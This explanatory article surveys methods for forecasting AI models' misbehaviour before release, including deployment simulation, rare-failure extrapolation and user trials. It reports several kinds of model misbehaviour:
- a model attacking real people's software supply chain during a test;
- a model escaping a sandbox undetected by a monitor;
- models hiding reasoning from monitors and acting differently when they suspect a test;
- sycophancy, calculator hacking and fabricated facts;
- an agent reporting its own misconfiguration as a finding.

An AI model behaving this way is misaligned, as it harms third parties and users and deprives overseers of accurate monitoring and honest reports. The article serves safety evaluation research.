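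OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale between forecast and real rates, over all 60 forecasts for three models. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so even a forecast of no change would probably correlate strongly with the real rates.

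Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts that had provoked misbehaviour in the past and covers nine kinds of harmful content. In the 13 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the existing test seven times. Three of the existing test's six errors concerned extremist content, for which every model had a failure rate of zero on that test, so it could not show a change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16.

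Nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot. Considering only the large changes also disadvantages the assumption of no change, because its error is then at least 1.5 by definition. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that assumption on eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour that changed by at least this much, but on only three of the nine that changed less. Williams and colleagues suspect that their simulation has a fixed bias, which would reduce accuracy most where the true change is small.

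The team had also registered two overall comparisons in advance, using a score based on how probable each forecast made the observed counts. They made the first GPT-5.4 forecasts just before the model's release in March 2026. In April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts. They later corrected two mistakes, both favouring the simulation. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if neither method were better.

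| Version | Simulation against no change | Simulation against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | Worse (p = 0.64) | Better (p = 0.13) |
| April, outcomes unseen | Better (p = 0.20) | Better (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | Worse (p = 0.66) | Better (p = 0.047) |

Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change. Its advantage over hard prompts is more convincing, but the researchers do not count the final result as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The score gives most weight to common misbehaviour. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools almost exactly offset its loss on fabricated facts, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

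Developers also want to discover new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search found it in that model's simulated replies in a retrospective test. It was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in these ChatGPT releases, and it was fairly common, so this is one success on an easy case. For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. They assumed the search would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs at a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average in a sample of this size, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They could therefore rule out new kinds of misbehaviour above roughly 2.86 per 100,000, but the search could have missed rarer ones.

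### Changed conversations and unfaithful simulations

A forecast can fail because people start having different conversations or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then simulated it again on its own conversations. Suppose the original forecast, based on GPT-5.2's conversations, is 20 cases per 100,000, the second simulation gives 30, and the real rate is 60. The two simulations differ only in the conversations, which account for a factor of 1.5. The second simulation and the real rate come from the same model and the same source of conversations, so the remaining factor of 2 in the threefold error must come from the simulation. The two errors can also be in opposite directions and partly cancel.

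For GPT-5.4, the simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging for the method because a developer can fix its own software but cannot control what users will ask. The result is weaker evidence that changes in users' conversations don't harm the forecasts, because the GPT-5 models were released within months of one another and did much the same job. A model with a major new ability could attract requests that no old conversation contains.

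Using more recent conversations might also improve the forecasts. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period, but now think the latest weeks might have been a better choice. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more over the life of one model than it changed from that model to the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the models' instructions during those periods may explain some of the variation.

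Models that use tools are harder to simulate. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and the result of each depends on files and network services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Real and simulated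 misbehaviour rates were also similar when GPT-5.4 simulated itself. But the method has not yet been fully tested on tool use, because the study forecasts GPT-5.5's behaviour as a coding agent without giving real rates for comparison.

Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and predictions from the public data were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due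 to chance. An auditor could therefore use public data to learn roughly which problems are common and which are rare, but would often be wrong about whether a new model misbehaves less than the last. WildChat may also work less well for other companies' models, because it consists of ChatGPT conversations.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognising, or reasoning about, the fact that it may be under test. It is a form of distribution shift, because tests contain cues that real use lacks, and a model that responds to those cues will behave differently in the two settings. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 2% when it does not. If it recognises 99% of test cases, the measured rate is

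0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.12%

If the model suspects a test in 5% of real conversations, its misbehaviour rate in use is about 1.9%, which is 16 times the rate measured in testing. Adding more test cases of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but would not correct the error.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from a test. They also used one monitor to search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and a second monitor to search for any reasoning about how someone might be checking or scoring its work.

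| Source of transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (repairing software) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
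| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Across the traditional tests, the detector labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as tests. It relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations come from real users, so they lack these features. The few real conversations that the detector mistook for tests mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

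The second and third columns matter more for forecasting, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. GPT-5.2 hardly ever mentioned being tested while it solved AIME problems. The 26.80% figure for scheming tests largely reflects one of the 15 tests it pools. That test, about sabotaging safety research, supplied over half the transcripts and had a rate of 43.68%, while eight of the other 14 had a rate of zero.

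The model thought about being tested slightly less often in simulation than in real use. A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because tool errors and other surprises make a model suspicious, and are more common in real use than in a simulation without invented tool responses.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where,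 when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a test result too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, and a forecaster needs to know the direction and size of the effect.

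Information for forecasting a model's misbehaviour rate before release is scarce. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but may not if it came from recognising the test.

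Anthropic measures how often evaluation awareness seems to affect a model's behaviour. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviews transcripts of safety audits, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test in a way that affected something it did. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored above the threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company hardly estimates how much better or worse this made the model behave. Without such an estimate, readers can't correct the published misbehaviour rates for this effect.

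### Less visible reasoning in newer models

Deployment simulation also depends on graders that recognise misbehaviour, and these graders often need the model's written reasoning to detect dishonesty. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is false. If models stop revealing this in their reasoning, the measured rate will fall both in the simulation and after release. The forecast would then look accurate even though both measurements missed dishonest replies.

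AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they have difficulty doing so consistently over tens of thousands of words.

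In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model, a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. Because the researchers asked for this behaviour, the experiment measures what the model can do, not how often it would do so unprompted.

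AISI also found signs of evaluation awareness. In 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such a test therefore provides little evidence about how the model behaves when it believes the situation is real.

These problems also affect broader judgements of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is unlikely. It supports this with several claims rather than a forecast rate, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

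METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not their alignment training or the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

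METR's reason for agreeing matters for forecasting. A more capable model with the same training might also be safe if the current model is safe because it is well aligned. But if the current model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, the forecast no longer applies once a successor has that ability.

### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Even a perfectly faithful simulation can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A sample without failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate.

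Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by measuring how close it came to failure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses at first may succeed on the thousandth attempt. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. Two queries can both yield a refusal when tried once, even if one has an elicitation probability of one in 100 and the other one in a billion.

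Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. To predict how high these will be, Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, and the two logarithms spread out probabilities that are extremely close to zero. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, shows that the highest values of many quantities follow one of a few standard patterns. Under the pattern assumed here, known as Gumbel, the share S of queries that score above ψ satisfies

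log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

for large ψ, where a is negative. In a deployment with n queries, the riskiest one should lie near the score that only 1/n of queries exceed. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives the forecast

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, calculate ψ for a larger n and convert it back into a probability. Each time n grows tenfold, −log p shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the test gives the first two rows below. The probability rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, so the number of zeros falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor again for each new row gives the rest.

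| Number of queries | Power of ten | Chance that the riskiest query succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failure. But according to the extrapolation, a set of 100,000 queries will probably include one that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts.

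Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models from 2024, using queries that another model had written to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, including some with only 100 queries, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, and a forecast of one in a billion instead of one in a million may make no practical difference.

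The extreme-value method did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which gives ordinary queries too much influence on the forecast for extreme ones. The bell curve underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. In forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given danger level, the extreme-value method was typically wrong by a factor of about six and the bell curve by a factor of thousands.

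In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would produce such an answer in more than half of attempts. They also forecast how often a model would choose self-preserving or power-seeking options in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, which are the instructions a developer gives a model. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, although multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

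These forecasts assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues did not test any other shift. The assumption is most doubtful for deliberate misuse, because attackers learn from failed attempts. If somebody publishes a jailbreak that works half the time and thousands of people copy it, the ten highest scores from a test run before the jailbreak appeared will not reflect it. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, while forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion queries in service would require a factor of a million.

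### Estimating a rare failure from a less safe model

Other methods estimate how often the model will comply with a single prompt. Sampling 100,000 replies would give a good estimate but take a lot of compute. Importance sampling instead draws replies from a second model that complies far more often. The tester weights each harmful reply by how likely the original model is to write it, compared with the second model. Suppose the second model complies half the time, and the original is on average 10,000 times less likely to write its harmful replies. The original then complies in about 0.5/10,000 of cases, or once in 20,000. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, cites a 2026 study by Angell and colleagues in which this method reduced the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20.

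Their own method uses mixtures of the two models. At each step, Pernice and Aranguri combine the two models' logits, which are the raw scores for the possible next tokens:

mixed logits = α · original + (1 − α) · less safe

The mixture is the original model at α = 1 and the less safe one at α = 0. Once the compliance rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. If a mixture complies 30% of the time at α = 0.5 and 3% at α = 0.7, the rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α. Extending the line to α = 1 gives a rate of about 0.1% for the original model, without the tester having to observe anything that rare.

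One test of this method used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy with the activation direction that controls refusal removed. The test took harmful prompts that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100 and predicted which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many replies. This comparison used AUROC, which measures how well the method ranks prompts, not whether its estimated rates are accurate.

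The approach needs a less safe version of the same model, which developers usually have but outsiders usually lack for commercial models. The straight line is also only an empirical pattern, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold elsewhere. To forecast a rate for a whole service, a developer would also need to know how often users send each kind of prompt. If a harmful request makes up one in a million messages and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the combined rate is one in a billion. An error in either figure changes the forecast by the same proportion.

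## What happens when people use the models

Deployment simulation replays messages that people have already sent, so it can forecast how a new model will reply to them, but not what people will do with the replies or ask next. Several studies of people working with models have found failures that tests of the model alone did not reveal.

### Medical advice with a real person asking

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues report a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a scenario about a patient, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and acted as that patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led to their choice. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of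 action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions, and participants' answers about conditions counted as correct if they named at least one on the list.

One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

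| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

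The control group was better at naming a relevant condition than the people who had a model. Its odds of success were 1.76 times as high, which would raise a rate of 33% to about 46%. The four groups did about equally well at choosing the course of action. The models were not especially good at that even on their own, so the result for conditions is more surprising.

The success rate fell in two stages. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, but only 69% of the time in conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The rate then fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions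 per conversation, and 34% of these were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers. Participants were therefore hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestion.

In one case, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Emergency care was right, because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, though Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency in the model. A doctor would normally ask how the headache started, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

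The models' scores on exam questions did not predict these results. The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, and in several cases they scored above 80% while participants had a success rate below 20%. The models' scores were also largely uncorrelated with how well participants did on the matching scenarios.

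Simulated patients were little better at predicting how real participants would do. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations with the three models, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. When simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real participants did, on average, only 2 or 3 points better at choosing a course of action and no better at naming conditions. These estimates are very uncertain because there were only ten scenarios per model. The trial is strong evidence that this simulation was too optimistic, but weaker evidence that no simulation could rank the scenarios.

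Because Bean and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, the difference between the groups must come from the tools and not from who chooses to use chatbots. The scenarios and models were the same with and without participants, so the loss must come from the interaction. But the participants were not ill, and the conditions were common ones. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or less clearly. The models also date from 2024. The researchers collected their data that autumn and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, by which time developers had replaced all three models with stronger ones. A stronger model might prompt users for more useful details, or it might only widen the gap between the answers it can give alone and what users learn from it.

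### What people infer from one good answer

The Oxford researchers decided what the participants would ask about. In ordinary use, people decide for themselves, and they tend to give a model the tasks they expect it to do well. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write a model's accuracy in use as

accuracy in use = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

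Here t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if not, and h(x | f) is the share of the person's questions to model f that are question x. A benchmark uses the same mix of questions for every model, but in this formula the mix depends on the model, because people form an opinion of the model from a few answers and use it to choose what to ask. The model's behaviour therefore causes some of the distribution shift.

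As a result, a more capable model can have lower accuracy in use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose someone has 100 questions of each kind. If they correctly conclude that the first model can only do arithmetic, they give it only those 100 questions and it gets them all right. If they conclude that the second model is good at mathematics in general, they give it all 300 and it gets 200 right. Its accuracy in use is 67%, although it can answer everything the first model can. The second model gives 100 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones, so it is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

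The researchers studied how people draw such conclusions with a survey that used questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. They left it unchanged for most random pairs of questions. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were more likely to lead to revisions, and collected 18,972 responses.

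A version of BERT fine-tuned on the responses predicted whether people would revise their estimates, with an AUROC of 0.81. A predictor that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. According to the BERT model, people are more likely to revise after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). Some of the revisions were mistaken. For example, people who saw Llama-2-70B work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong.

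Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well people's predicted expectations matched the models' results. They varied the weight on mistakes to represent users who rely on a model only if they are at least 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% sure it will be right. The table shows three of the models, and higher scores are better.

| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
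| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% setting and the worst at 99%, and the researchers conclude that large models can cause false confidence when mistakes do a lot of harm. The evidence for this is weaker than the theory. At the 99% setting, right answers barely affect the score, which is roughly the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong. People would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, and Alpaca about 61%.

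The score also doesn't reflect how many mistakes a model makes, because the researchers divide by the highest score each model could have reached. Suppose a strong model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and a weak one gets 60 wrong. With the expectations above, the strong model has the lower score, even though it gives people far fewer chances to trust a wrong answer. The survey therefore supports the claim that people expect slightly too much of a strong model on the questions it can't answer, but it doesn't establish that using a strong model would harm them more than using a weak one. The participants didn't use a model for anything, and they saw only one answer from an unnamed model. People who have used chatbots for years may have learned to expect different things.

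### An update that passed its user trial

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had beforehand:

- Offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.
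- In a trial with a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

Despite a vague unease about the update, OpenAI released it because the numbers were good and the signals from users were positive. The rollout finished on a Friday, and the problem was clear by Sunday. On Monday the company began to restore the previous version.

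The user trial measured success poorly, although its realistic inputs should have made it the best forecast of the three. Real users asked their own questions, so the inputs were close to those the model received after release. OpenAI judges such trials by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers and how much they use the product. The update had also introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which the company believes helped cause the problem, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Since the model had been trained partly to earn users' approval, their approval in the trial was weak evidence that nothing was wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

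People had also changed how they used the model. OpenAI says that many had begun to ask for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier and was not a main focus of its work at the time. Flattery does more harm in personal advice than in help with a spreadsheet.

Afterwards, the company added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trial looks good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known limitations of each update.

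We can't tell from one incident how often this process fails. OpenAI says it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Even if exactly one of the five had gone wrong, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The incident is also weak evidence about whether testers' intuitions predict failures. Their intuitions look good in this case because the release failed, but nobody outside the company knows how often testers felt the same way about an update that turned out well.

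Measuring how often a failure occurs in use requires counting it in real conversations, as Anthropic did for sycophancy in a 2026 study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to results quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. A developer who looked only at the average could miss these higher rates, and the average would rise if more people began to ask about their relationships.

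### Work for an employer

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could do its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, from October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one try at each task, without human help.

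Epoch scored the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that this is still a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

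In November, Epoch tested six newer models and again graded their work by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard on any task, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of scores from many benchmarks. A higher score on the index doesn't always mean better work. In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but did no better on Epoch's tasks.

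An index can mislead partly because it averages over different strengths. Lee splits the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematical part but only 164 on the software part, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The higher mathematics score doesn't help an employer who needs software. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and Hong and colleagues found that the models did worst on open-ended tasks that call for judgement.

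The test has too few tasks to compare models finely. Suppose the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 11 tasks, as in October, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference would extend about 17 points either way, so Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra could differ substantially despite their tie. The tasks also come from a single organisation, and model rankings can depend on the kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, but also called the model bad at software engineering.

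The absence of any complete success also needs careful interpretation, because Epoch kept only tasks that models had not yet mastered. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

The average score also doesn't show how close a model is to doing a whole task. If a task had 20 requirements and a model met each one independently 65% of the time, it would meet all of them less than once in 5,000 attempts. At 95% it would succeed in 36% of attempts, and at 99% in 82%. Real requirements are not independent, but this example shows how a model could improve steadily for years without finishing a task and then suddenly become usable.

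Some of Epoch AI's staff have made forecasts that anyone can check. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to automate parts of his own job. *How close is AI to taking my job* gives his probabilities that a model will do each task well enough for him to want to use the result. For analysing data and writing a publishable article about it, he gave 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by around the start of 2029. For moving an article from Google Docs to Epoch's websites, including footnotes, he gave 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by the middle of 2028. If models fail at both tasks this year, that will be a weak test of his judgement, because anyone who expected slow progress would have made similar forecasts. An early success at either task would be more informative.
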